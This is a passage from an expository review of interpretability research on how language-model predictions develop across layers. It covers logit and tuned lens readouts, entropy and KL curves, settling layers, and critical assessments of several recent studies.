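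A component's effect on the prediction can also be entirely indirect. The sum at the final position includes only what sublayers added there. For example, a feed-forward sublayer may add “Texas” to the state at “Dallas”, and an attention head may later carry that information to the end of the prompt. The sum then attributes the feed-forward sublayer's effect on the answer “Austin” to the head, or to a sublayer that acts on the head's output.

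Direct and total effects can differ in large models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied how DeepMind's language model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. The paper used activation patching to measure the total effects of the 45 components with the largest direct effects on the correct answer. The total effects followed the direct ones "only somewhat", and the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.

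Normalisation is one way this compensation happens. When a researcher removes a component, the state usually becomes shorter, so the next normalisation amplifies what remains. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes this as a form of self-repair, the tendency of a model to make up for missing parts. Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant when a researcher removes it.

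Later layers also respond to earlier ones in an ordinary run. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the additions of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the cosine similarity averaged about −0.2, mostly in the first two thirds of the layers. If two such additions have equal length, the second cancels a fifth of the first. GPT-2 and Phi do not show this pattern, so results about GPT-2 may understate how often layers cancel each other's additions.

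To test whether one layer's addition causes the reversal in the next, Patrawala and colleagues changed the size of the first addition. The more they enlarged it, the more strongly the next layer opposed it. They also used derivatives to see how a layer responds to different directions in its input. If the layer responds to a small vector d by adding λd, the stream then contains (1 + λ)d, so the layer removes the vector completely when λ is −1. Among the main directions of the previous layer's addition, the values of λ clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the next layer cancels some directions almost entirely and strengthens others.

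Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At “202” in “1,808,202”, for example, a layer might add features for “hundred”, “thousand” and “million”, and the next might remove the first two. They did not test this interpretation, and the cancelled directions need not correspond to words. When they removed a layer's addition entirely, the next layer sometimes added a vector pointing in the same direction as the missing one. This effect was strongest in early layers. They caution that such a large change puts the model in a state it never reaches in normal use.

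## The average course from early guesses to the final token

Layers promote some words, suppress others and partly cancel each other's additions. Averaging over many token positions hides most of these opposing changes and gives one curve for the whole model. The curve usually shows KL divergence, entropy, top-1 agreement or rank at each layer. The same predictions can seem to change gradually on one of these measures and abruptly, or hardly at all, on another.

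### How the measures can disagree

A vocabulary of two tokens, “the” and “Paris”, is enough to show how far the measures can diverge.

| Final probability of “Paris” | Probability of “Paris” in the readout | KL divergence | Entropy of the readout | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.65 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.0008 | 0.69 | 0 |

A readout that gives the final top token a probability of 0.51 has the right top token but is nearly undecided. A readout that gives it 0.05 is as concentrated as the final distribution, but on the wrong word. When the final distribution is almost tied, a tiny difference can change the top token.

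Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) report both KL divergence and top-1 agreement for this reason in *From Words to Amino Acids*. They studied 26 protein language models, which predict amino acids instead of words and have a vocabulary of about 20 tokens. Using tuned lenses and 40 protein sequences, they compared each layer's readout with the final distribution. In many of the models, agreement is already fairly high in early layers and stays stable through much of the network. KL divergence stays level or falls slightly at first, then declines more clearly in later layers. Together, these results suggest that the top amino acid is often fixed well before the last layer, while later layers adjust the probabilities around it. A reader who saw only the agreement curve could conclude that the later layers do almost nothing, while one who saw only the KL curve could conclude that the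 prediction forms late.

Not all protein models follow this pattern. In ESM2, Siji and colleagues' main example, agreement starts lower and rises towards the end, with the largest gains in the final layers of the bigger models, so late layers must still change many top tokens. Protein models' small vocabulary also makes early agreement easier. A random choice among 20 tokens matches the final one 5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.002 per cent for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Early agreement in protein models is therefore weak evidence that text models also settle on a top token early.

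KL curves from different studies are not always comparable either. Siji and colleagues compute KL(P‖Q), where P is the final distribution and Q is the readout, while *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) computes KL(Q‖P). KL(P‖Q) is large when the readout gives little probability to tokens that are likely in the final distribution, and KL(Q‖P) is large when the readout gives a lot of probability to tokens that are unlikely in it. For the starting state of the toy model in the first section, KL(P‖Q) is 1.84 and KL(Q‖P) is 2.33.

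Distance from the final distribution is also a poor measure of the vocabulary shift, the change in the readout from one layer to the next. If the final token is “tree”, a readout can switch from “dog” to “car” without getting any closer. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) measures these steps directly, using the logit lens on 50 models. The median divergence between neighbouring layers is 3.0 bits per byte of text, compared with medians of 2.2 between complete models of different types and 0.40 between a model and its fine-tuned version. So one layer often changes the readout more than switching to another type of model would. The steps vary widely, with a standard deviation of 13, and some of the change probably comes from the logit lens's bias, which differs between layers.

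Rank can reveal progress that top-1 agreement misses, since a token may climb from 20,000th to 50th place long before it comes first. According to *LLM Microscope* (2025), rank follows probability only loosely but can be a more direct guide to which token a model is likely to output. Mean rank is sensitive to outliers. If the final token ranks first at 99 positions and 50,000th at one, the mean is 501. It is more robust to record the layer at which the token enters the top k, or to count how many of the highest-ranked tokens two distributions share, as *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) does with the top five tokens in Qwen2.5 models. Counting shared tokens also makes near-ties for first place matter less.

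### The rise and fall of entropy

Entropy is the only one of the four measures that doesn't refer to the final output. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2025) computed the entropy of logit lens readouts in 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 100 million to 9 billion parameters. The models generated text from a blank prompt, and the curves are averages over 32 tokens. In the Llama models, entropy starts low, rises to a long plateau and falls near the end, while in the GPT models it starts high and gradually declines.

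The rise is therefore not a general feature of these curves, which begin after the first layer. If GPT-2's curve began at the embedding instead, it would rise before it fell, because the readout of the embedding puts almost all its probability on the input token and so has an entropy close to zero.

Within a model family, the curves of small and large models line up when plotted against the share of layers completed instead of the layer number. The curves also depend on the task. In one test, models had to continue a story, count its words, or identify its main idea or subject. A simple classifier could tell the three tasks apart from the entropy curves alone, scoring 0.95 to 0.98, where chance is 0.5. An average over mixed text therefore combines curves of different shapes.

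Ali and colleagues interpret a rise in entropy as the model adding candidate tokens and a fall as the model removing them. They define the candidates at a layer as the smallest set of tokens that together hold 60 per cent of the probability. In four models, changes in entropy and in the number of candidates had rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.88, so entropy is a reasonable proxy for the number of likely tokens in a readout. Neighbouring layers also shared many of their candidates.

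It is much weaker evidence for a strategy of first collecting candidates and then choosing among them. In the toy model, entropy rises from 0.37 to 0.66 and then falls to 0.19, although every layer adds the same vector. Under the 60 per cent rule, there is only one candidate at every layer. Whenever probability moves smoothly from one token to another, both are likely at some point in between. The low entropy at the start of a Llama model may similarly come from a readout concentrated on a token unrelated to the next word.

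Ali and colleagues also skipped the layers with the largest rises or falls in entropy while models answered multiple-choice questions. In the Llama models, skipping the single layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. The layer's position may be a simpler explanation for this than its effect on entropy. Entropy starts low in these models, so its largest rise probably comes in one of the first layers, and every later layer depends on those. The researchers tried skipping random layers for comparison, but a random choice would rarely include that particular layer. In three of the four Gemma models, skipping the layers with the largest rises did more damage than skipping those with the largest falls, but the fourth showed the opposite.

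Hu reports that logit lens entropy also rises and then falls in six newer models with 7 to 21 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20B. Entropy falls around the middle of the network, before the top token settles, while KL divergence declines gradually. The readout can therefore narrow to a few tokens before the final top token ranks first. In gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B, the fall closely follows an S-shaped curve. This shape calls for cautious interpretation because, as the toy model shows, steadily growing differences between logits can also produce it.

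Hu computed entropy from only the 256 most probable tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. This can distort the values for early layers. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.5 and 100,000 others share the rest equally. The full entropy is about 6.4, but the truncated version leaves out nearly all of the 100,000 tokens and is only 0.03, which makes the readout look almost certain.

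The sample was also narrow, with only nine prompts on three topics. The models always chose the most probable next token, which led some of them into loops. In one run of 2,048 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B produced only 45 distinct tokens. An average over such a run counts nearly the same situation many times. Hu's study is useful evidence that newer models can show the rise and fall, but it doesn't establish how common the pattern is in ordinary text.

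### Frequent words in the first layers

A curve of entropy or KL divergence doesn't show which words the early readouts contain. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) examined those words by applying existing tuned lenses to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers gave the models passages from English Wikipedia that stopped at random points and recorded the top token at every layer.

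To sort these tokens by frequency, they counted how often each one occurs in English Wikipedia. They counted separately for each model because the models split text into tokens differently.

| Place of the token by frequency | Share of the Wikipedia text |
|---|---|
| 1st to 10th | 23–25% |
| 11th to 100th | 16–20% |
| 101st to 1,000th | 16–21% |
| All others | 35–40% |

In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the top predictions after the first layer are among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about 33 per cent at the output. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent make up about 10 per cent of the early top predictions, and their share roughly quadruples by the last layer. The other three models show a similar shift from frequent to rarer tokens.

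Gupta and colleagues also measured how often a layer's top token differs from the final one. In Pythia-6.9B, later layers replace about 80 per cent of first-layer choices that are among the ten most frequent tokens, and close to 100 per cent of those outside the top hundred. The researchers call the overall process “guess, then refine”, in which the early layers predict common words because they lack context, and later layers replace most of them.

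These figures give a rough check on how much the early readouts depend on the text. If a fifth of the frequent-word guesses survive, those guesses alone match the final token at about 15 per cent of all positions. A readout that always showed "the" would probably match at less than 10 per cent, since "the" makes up only 4 to 5 per cent of the text. The early readouts must therefore use some information about the input, though possibly only the current token. After "of", for example, "the" is a good guess even without the rest of the sentence. This fits the earlier comparison with word-pair tables, which could account for most or all of what Lombardo and colleagues' tuned lenses recovered after one layer.

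### Whether the frequent words come from the lens

A tuned lens may predict common words when a hidden state carries little information about the next token, because the output that minimizes its training loss is then close to the average of the model's final distributions. Common words have the highest probabilities in that average even if they seldom rank first in the individual distributions.

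Suppose a model gives “the” a probability of 0.4 in each of three contexts and gives the remaining 0.6 to “cat” in the first, “dog” in the second and “tree” in the third. If the early states do not distinguish the contexts, the best possible readout gives “the” 0.4 and the other three words 0.2 each. Its top token is therefore always “the”, although “the” is never the model's final top token. Someone who applied the measures of Gupta and colleagues would find that all the early guesses are frequent words and that later layers overturn every one. But those early guesses come from the trained lens, which supplies the average over the three contexts, rather than from the model itself.

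The researchers address this concern in three ways. First, they compared each token's average probability in the readouts with its average probability at the output of Pythia-6.9B. With the tuned lens, the two match even in early layers, whereas the logit lens greatly underestimates the probability of frequent words. They conclude that the tuned lens doesn't give frequent words extra probability. But the example above would also pass this test, since the average probability of "the" is 0.4 in both the readouts and the final distributions. A lens that falls back on the average would be expected to produce matching averages, so this test cannot rule out the concern.

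Their second argument is that frequent words dominate only in early layers, although every layer's lens has the same training objective. This is good evidence that early states contain less usable information about the next token than later ones. It doesn't show whether the frequent words come from the states or from the lens, because a lens that falls back on the average when the state is uninformative would produce the same pattern.

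Third, they point to the retrained lens described earlier, which received a thousand times fewer updates for “the”. In Pythia-6.9B, “the” was still the second most common top token in early layers, far ahead of other tokens with a similar number of updates. But this ablation changes the weight of only one of the ten most frequent tokens, and training still rewards the lens for approximating the average distribution for all the other words.

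The logit lens, which has no trained part, shows the opposite pattern, with most early top tokens coming from outside the thousand most frequent tokens. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to poor decoding, noting that this group contains tens of thousands of tokens. Their explanation is plausible, since the logit lens often produces nonsense in early layers. Even so, the frequent-word finding depends on using a trained lens.

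The tuned lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also supports the objection, because its advantage in the early layers came from the constant vector b. A lens that relied on b alone would always show the same token, probably a very common one. Such a lens would produce 100 per cent, so the 75 per cent in Pythia-6.9B is another sign that the state influences the readout there.

The study is therefore good evidence that early states carry little context that a linear map can turn into the right word, but weaker evidence that the early layers themselves predict frequent words. The later layers never receive the readout, so they can produce “cat” without first replacing a guess of “the”.

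The four models date from 2019 to 2024. Hu's study of newer models uses the logit lens, so it does not directly test the frequent-word finding. Lombardo and colleagues' tuned lenses for Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 show a steady rise in agreement with the final token, which fits gradual refinement, but agreement alone doesn't show whether the early mismatches are common words. Running the same test with tuned lenses on newer models, along with a control lens trained without access to the text, would show how much of the pattern is due to the models.

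### Depth by type of word

Gupta and colleagues also measured how early different types of words reach first place. They ran each model on 100,000 passages per word class, sorted the predicted words by class and recorded the first layer at which the tuned lens ranked the final token first. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as “the” reach first place around layer 5 on average. Prepositions and punctuation are also early, but nouns, verbs and adjectives don't reach first place until nearly layer 20. At layer 10, the top token is almost twice as likely to match the final one when the final token is a function word or punctuation mark as when it is a content word.

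Much of this difference may follow from the frequent-word result. If early readouts show “the” at most positions, they will be right whenever the model's final prediction is “the”. A lens that always showed “the” would place every such prediction at the first layer without detecting any computation. In a further test, the researchers record the last time a token enters first place. This rules out brief early matches, but not a constant “the”, which never leaves first place. Comparing nouns and function words of equal frequency would separate the effect of word class from that of frequency.

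### Answers of several tokens

Another experiment used factual questions from the MQuAKE dataset, with answers one to three tokens long. For example, the correct continuation of "The Statue of Liberty is located in" is "New York City". Gupta and colleagues kept only the cases the model answered correctly, then measured the layer at which each answer token first became the tuned lens's top prediction.

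| Token of the answer | Pythia-6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only token of a one-token answer | about layer 15 | about layer 20 |
| First token of a longer answer | about layer 25 | about layer 25 |

For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the average layers are about 27 for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. The researchers suggest that the first token is harder because the model has to choose the direction of the whole answer. Once "New" is in the text, "York" is much easier to predict. The word-pair account implies the same order, since a lens could often predict "York" from "New" without using the question. But an average of layer 12 for the third token is too late for word pairs to explain everything.

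The comparison between positions is weakened by differences in the prompts. For two-token answers, Pythia-6.9B has 353 prompts for the first token but 2,085 for the second, so some of the difference in depth may come from different facts. The researchers also examined incorrect answers, using the Gemini 2.5 model to identify where each answer ended. In these, the second token of two-token answers still appeared at an earlier layer than the first, but the first token of a longer answer no longer needed more layers than a one-token answer. The finding that later tokens need fewer layers therefore seems more robust than the finding that the first token of a longer answer needs more.

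Averaging only the layers where tokens first appear as the top prediction can also hide differences in how long a model takes to settle. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, used the logit lens on questions whose answers were in one of several documents. When the relevant document was in the middle of the input, the correct token first became the top prediction at about the usual depth, but it took many more layers to stay there consistently than when the document was at the beginning or end.

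### Later appearance and more computation

Gupta and colleagues interpret the differences between words as a sign that models use more layers for harder predictions. A copying task is a useful comparison because the task stays the same while the words change. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts in which a sequence such as A B C D appears once, then A B C appears again, and the model has to produce D.

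Bayat Makou and colleagues searched five Pythia models for small sets of connections that are sufficient for copying. They found no reliable evidence that the models copy rare and frequent tokens by different computations. The sets for rare tokens were systematically larger than those for frequent ones, but connections found for one frequency group generally worked for the others too. The researchers did not test for differences at the level of token positions or of features inside a component.

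A rare token may appear later in the readout than a frequent one because its logit started further behind, even if the model computes both in the same way. Suppose each layer adds 1 to the logit of the correct token and leaves the others unchanged. A frequent token that starts 2 behind the leading token takes first place after three layers, while a rare token that starts 5 behind needs six.

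## Gradual averages and sudden changes in single predictions

Both tokens in that example take first place within a single layer, although their logits rise evenly. Averaging over many predictions hides such switches. Suppose that in each of 100 predictions, the final token's probability jumps from 0 to 1 at a single layer. Five predictions jump at layer 11, five at layer 12, and so on up to layer 30. The average probability is 0 at layer 10, then rises by 0.05 per layer until it reaches 1. If the probability in every prediction instead rose by 0.05 per layer over the same layers, the average would follow the same line.

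A sudden change in the average implies sudden changes in many single predictions. If the average over 100 predictions rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in one layer, at least 60 of them must have gained more than 0.5 there, because no prediction can gain more than 1. A gradual change in the average can occur whether single predictions change suddenly or gradually.

### How to tell the two cases apart

One way to tell sudden changes from gradual ones is to measure how much the predictions vary at a single layer. At layer 20 of the example, the average probability is 0.5 in both cases. If the changes are sudden, half the probabilities are 0 and half are 1, so the standard deviation is 0.5. If the changes are gradual, every probability is 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.

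Researchers can also line up the curves before averaging them. They find the layer at which each prediction changes most, call it layer 0, and average the shifted curves. The average then shows a step if the individual changes are sudden and a slope if they are gradual. As a control, researchers can shuffle these layers among the predictions, so that each curve is lined up on another prediction's layer. If the predictions switch at different layers, the step should turn back into a slope.

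The shuffled control doesn't remove every artefact. Suppose a slow curve has 20 steps that vary randomly around 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest step will be about 0.14 on average, so lining up such curves on their largest steps produces a jump almost three times the average step. This jump also disappears after shuffling. A safer test would be to find the switching layer with one wording of a prompt and measure the change with another.

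A third measure is the number of layers a change takes, such as the number a probability needs to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. This number depends on how fast the logits grow, because even steady growth can produce a sudden change in probability, as in the toy model. In a choice between two tokens, a logit lead that grows by 0.5 per layer takes about nine layers to cover that range, while one that grows by 5 per layer takes less than one.

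We can't tell from the top token alone whether a prediction changes gradually or suddenly, because one top token replaces another between one layer and the next even when the scores change slowly. The top token may also change several times. In Kongmanee's experiment, the correct answer sometimes reached first place many layers before it stayed there.

### Settling layers in six open models

The settling layer is the earliest layer from which the readout's top token matches the final layer's top token and no longer changes. Hu used the logit lens to measure it for every token that six open models generated. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B to 85 per cent in gpt-oss-20B, and was above half in five of the six models. If tokens were equally likely to settle at any layer, the share would be 25 per cent.

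In gpt-oss-20B, the median token settled at about the 21st of 24 layers. In five of the models, the mean settling layer was lower than the median, which indicates that a minority of tokens settled much earlier than the rest. These results and the gradual fall in average KL divergence fit predictions that switch at different layers. They also fit predictions that all approach their final form slowly and change their top token along the way.

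The low figure for Llama-3.1-8B may be due more to the text than to the model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has the same 32-layer design and started from the same weights, but more than half of its tokens settled in the last quarter. It also produced 311 distinct tokens in the run where Llama-3.1-8B looped through only 45. A model in a loop can copy the next token from the previous round, which plausibly makes its predictions settle earlier. Running both models on the same fixed text would show how much of the difference remains.

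The high figures may be partly due to the logit lens. Lombardo and colleagues' trained maps recovered many final tokens long before the logit lens did, so a token can settle late in the readout because the logit lens can't decode it from earlier layers. Under this definition, a near-tie can also greatly delay settling. If the final token leads at every layer from 5 onward except layer 30, where another token is slightly more likely, it counts as settling at layer 31.

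### The order in which ranks become fixed

After the top token has settled, later layers can still change the rest of the ranking. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) studied the order in which the places in the ranking settle. They applied the logit lens to the 48-layer GPT-2 model on 60,000 tokens of news text, and recorded the layer after which each of the top five places kept the same token. In one example, “toy” settles in first place at layer 44, “ball” in second at layer 45 and “ribbon” in third at layer 46.

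On average, first place became fixed earliest, followed by second place, and so on down to fifth. The researchers measured how closely each position's sequence of layers followed this order, counting ties as disagreements. The agreement was moderate but higher than in any of 1,000 tests in which they shuffled the layers within each sequence. An image classifier showed the same order, and a speech recognition model showed it for the top three places.

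The analysis includes only positions where the top token is fixed by 85 per cent of the model's depth, which slightly favours the reported order. If first and second place were equally likely to become fixed at any depth, independently of each other, first place would become fixed before second in 57.5 per cent of the included cases instead of 50. But this restriction can't explain the order among the lower places.

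Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model treats each place in its ranking of predicted tokens as a separate task, determining the top token first and then switching to the second. They trained a simple classifier to identify the current task from the model's internal state alone, and it was right 91 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

The same study provides the strongest evidence against this proposal. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the top four places also tended to become fixed in order, and the classifier reached 86 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent by chance. An untrained model hasn't learned to make decisions about words, so neither result requires a learned sequence of tasks.

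The spacing of the scores offers a simpler explanation. If the number of tokens falls off roughly exponentially towards the highest scores, the expected gap between first and second place is twice the gap between second and third, and three times the gap between third and fourth. Small changes in later layers can reverse a small gap more easily than a large one, so the lower places would keep changing for longer even if no layer treated them differently from first place.

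The researchers also intervened in the trained model. They chose pairs of positions in the same text where the model predicted the same token but settled on it at very different layers, such as 25 and 40. They then copied a state from the early-settling position into the late-settling one. If the copied state came from the layer where the early position settled, or from a higher layer, the late position usually settled immediately. If it came from a lower layer, this almost never happened.

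Lioubashevski and colleagues interpret this sharp difference as evidence for a switch. But the experiment copies the whole state, including the word scores that already put the final token first. The layers above kept that token first in the original run, so they would probably do the same after the copy, with or without a separate signal that the task is complete. A better test would move only the supposed signal and leave the word scores unchanged.

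Hu combines this order with the early fall in entropy to suggest three steps: the probability concentrates on a few tokens, the top token settles, and then the runners-up settle. This sequence is plausible, but it combines average results from different models, so it doesn't establish that a single prediction goes through all three steps.

### Late settling and correct answers

If late changes reflect additional computation, responses with more of them might be more accurate. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, tested this on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They compared each layer's readout Q with the final distribution P using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

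JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½ H(P) − ½ H(Q)

where H is entropy. Unlike KL divergence, this measure has an upper limit and doesn't depend on which distribution comes first. A token settles at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or lower. The researchers call it a “deep-thinking token” if this happens in roughly the last 15 per cent of the layers, which in a 36-layer model means layer 31 or later.

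A token can settle earlier under this definition than under Hu's. Suppose a readout comes close to the final distribution at layer 10, moves to another word at layer 11 and returns at layer 34. The token settles at layer 10 under the deep-thinking definition and at layer 34 under Hu's. The deep-thinking measure therefore misses some late changes in the prediction that readers would expect it to count, given its name.

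Chen and colleagues tested eight model settings on four sets of difficult maths and science questions, with 25 responses per question. For each combination of model and question set, they sorted the responses into five groups by their share of deep-thinking tokens, then correlated the groups' shares with their average accuracy. The correlation averaged 0.69 over the 32 combinations and was negative in only two. The best confidence-based measure had a correlation of 0.61. Response length had a correlation of −0.59, so longer responses tended to be less accurate.

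A correlation across five group averages can greatly overstate how well the share of deep-thinking tokens predicts whether a single response is correct. If the groups' accuracies were 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54 per cent, and their shares were evenly spaced, the correlation would be exactly 1, but knowing a response's share would barely help predict whether it was correct.

The type of text may also explain part of the result. In an example from gpt-oss-120B, words such as “and” and “is” settled early, while answer symbols and the tokens after “+” and “=” settled late. A response made up mostly of calculations would therefore have a higher share of late-settling tokens than one with long passages of explanation. The measure might reflect concise mathematical work instead of extra computation on comparable tokens. Even in that example, the answer “13” settled at gradually earlier layers after its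 first appearance.

Comparing responses to the same question removes some of these differences. For each question, Chen and colleagues generated 48 responses and took a majority vote among the half with the highest share, which they estimated from only the first 50 tokens of each response. With gpt-oss-120B at its medium reasoning setting, this gave 94.7 per cent accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 92.7 per cent for a vote among all 48. In another comparison, they report 90.0 per cent for what appears to be the same full vote, a discrepancy larger than the gain from using only half the responses.

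The selected half beat the shortest half, and it beat the most confident half on three of the four question sets. The comparison doesn't include a randomly chosen half, which might do nearly as well as the full vote. The results are reasonable evidence that late settling contains some information about a response's quality, but weak evidence that late revision improves the response.

Predictions that settle early can also be more accurate. Lioubashevski and colleagues looked at cases where GPT-2's first choice was wrong. Its second choice was correct 32 per cent of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the output, and 17 per cent of the time if it settled only in the last layer. This may be because easy predictions both settle early and are correct more often. The relationship between depth and accuracy therefore probably depends on which tokens one compares.

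### A sudden jump in multiple-choice answers

*The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) reports that even the average changes abruptly. The researchers gave four models 100 questions from each of four datasets, with answer options labelled A to D. They applied the logit lens at the end of the prompt and ranked the four letters against one another at every layer. They define the hard decision layer as the one where the average rank of the model's eventual choice improves most.

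The results for CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, show how much the models differ.

| Model | Hard decision layer | Average rank of final choice, one layer earlier | Average rank at that layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 2.42 | 1.01 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 2.54 | 1.52 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
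| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 1.97 | 1.36 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 2.45 | 1.73 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

The paper describes the accuracies before and after the jump in one place as values for the layer just before the jump and the layer where it occurs, and in another as averages over all layers on each side. The ranks are easier to interpret because they refer to two neighbouring layers.

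For Qwen3-4B, those ranks are good evidence that individual readouts change suddenly. The average rank at layer 24 is 2.42, close to the 2.5 that random ordering would give. At layer 25 the average is 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.10, as it would be if the eventual choice ranked first in 99 questions and second in one. So most of the answers must have moved into first place among the four letters within a single layer.

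Llama changes less completely. About two thirds of the remaining improvement in rank comes at layer 18, and accuracy then rises from 0.63 to 0.80, so many of its answers are still unsettled at that layer. Its hard decision layer also isn't the same for every dataset. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, it was layer 23 at first and layer 18 after the researchers trained the model further on similar questions. The layer stayed the same in the other seven comparisons before and after such training.

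Every uneven curve has a steepest layer, and the definition sets no minimum size for the change there, so finding one isn't in itself evidence of a decision. On SuperGPQA, Granite's steepest layer accounts for only about a third of the remaining improvement in rank. The jump in Qwen is important because it is too large to plausibly come from random variation in a smooth curve.

It is harder to tell whether the model makes its choice at layer 25 or has already made it in a form the logit lens can't read. The readout would also jump if layer 25 only converted an existing choice into the form the model uses for output.

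An experiment by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal supports this concern. They gave Qwen the same questions with different option labels. The questions came from QASC, a dataset that requires combining facts.

| Labels | Accuracy before layer 25 | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| i, ii, iii, iv | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

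When the options are labeled with Roman numerals, Qwen's final accuracy is at least as high as with the other labels, but much more of the improvement comes after layer 25. Because the content of the questions is the same, the difference probably lies in how the model connects an answer with its label, or in how soon the lens can read the label. The researchers suggest that Roman numerals may be less common as option labels in the training data.

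The researchers also looked at free text that Qwen wrote while solving maths word problems. The top token again stabilised around layer 25, although the pattern was less clear. They consider this a possible sign that the hard decision layer extends beyond multiple-choice questions. The same pattern would be expected if the logit lens just became more reliable around this layer.

A third possibility is that the model computes the answer at earlier token positions, such as those of the options, and attention carries it to the end of the prompt at layer 25. The readouts come only from that last position, so the answer's arrival there would look like a decision made at that layer. A classifier trained on the states at each layer could show whether the answer is present earlier in another form. Activation patching at the option positions could then show where changing a state still changes the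 answer. The readouts alone show only that the lens output changes suddenly at one position.

### Inputs halfway between two countries

An ambiguous input makes it possible to look for a sudden choice without relying on the output matrix. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 embeddings that were mixtures of two country names. For two countries X and Y, such a mixture has the form

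e = (1 − α) · e(X) + α · e(Y)

where α runs from 0 for pure X to 1 for pure Y. In the early layers, the state follows the mixture smoothly, so a small change in α causes a small change in the state. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, where the Jacobian lens also begins to show coherent words, the state snaps to one country or the other. A small change in α near the tipping point can then change which country the state represents.

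This is better evidence for an either-or choice than a jump in the logit lens, because it compares the states themselves. But it shows a sudden change as the input varies, which doesn't require a sudden change from one layer to the next. Suppose each layer multiplies the state's distance from the midpoint by 1.5 until the state matches the one for either country. A mixture of 51 per cent X and 49 per cent Y starts one percentage point from the midpoint. After ten layers that distance has grown 58-fold, enough to reach X. The outcome depends sharply on the mixture, even though the change builds up over several layers.

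Averaging could blur this result too. If one pair of countries switches at α = 0.4 and another at α = 0.6, an average over many such pairs would change gradually even if each pair switched sharply. The researchers compare their findings with "ignition", the sudden, competitive way information is thought to become conscious in the brain, but say it is unclear whether the competition in the model is equally sharp.

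### Small and large diffusion models

Diffusion language models also revise their predictions gradually, starting with corrupted or masked text and refining all positions together over many denoising steps. Each step is a complete pass through the layers, so a change between steps is not the same as a change between layers.

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) studied when the topic, sentiment and style of a text form in four such models. MDLM and SEDD have 124 million parameters each, DREAM has 7 billion and LLaDA has 8 billion. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a state down into a small number of active features, and selected features that distinguish, for example, sports from business news. They then tracked the average strength of these features as the models generated text.

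In the small models, the topic forms early and quickly. MDLM's topic features reach half of their total change after 2 per cent of the denoising steps, while its sentiment features take 23 per cent. The first eighth of the process accounts for 71 per cent of the growth in topic features in MDLM and 75 per cent in SEDD, compared with 12.5 per cent if the rise were even.

The large models follow different patterns. In LLaDA, the topic forms gradually, with about a third or less of the growth in the first part, but sentiment features grow mostly in the first part. In DREAM, all the measured growth takes place in the last quarter. The researchers attribute this to DREAM having started from the weights of an ordinary model that predicts one token after another. The comparison is weak evidence for an effect of size because it covers only four models, which also differ in design and training.

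The timing seems to affect the text the models produce. When Zhou and colleagues strengthened the features for a desired topic, sentiment or style mainly during the steps in which those features normally grow, they balanced control and text quality better than when they strengthened them equally at every step. This makes it less likely that the measured timing is only a by-product of how they selected the features.

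The curves are averages over many generated texts. MDLM's topic features grow so strongly at the start that much of the change must come early in many texts. LLaDA's gradual curve is harder to interpret, because the topic might form slowly in each text or appear suddenly at a different step in each one.

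## Intermediate words that are neither input nor output

When Llama 2 translates the French word “fleur” into Chinese, the correct next token is “花”, but readouts from the middle layers favour “flower”, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Related words also appear in intermediate layers when models name a capital city or answer a two-step question. If the model uses these words to reach its answer, the final word may appear only in later layers, instead of being weakly visible from the start.

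### From French to Chinese by way of English

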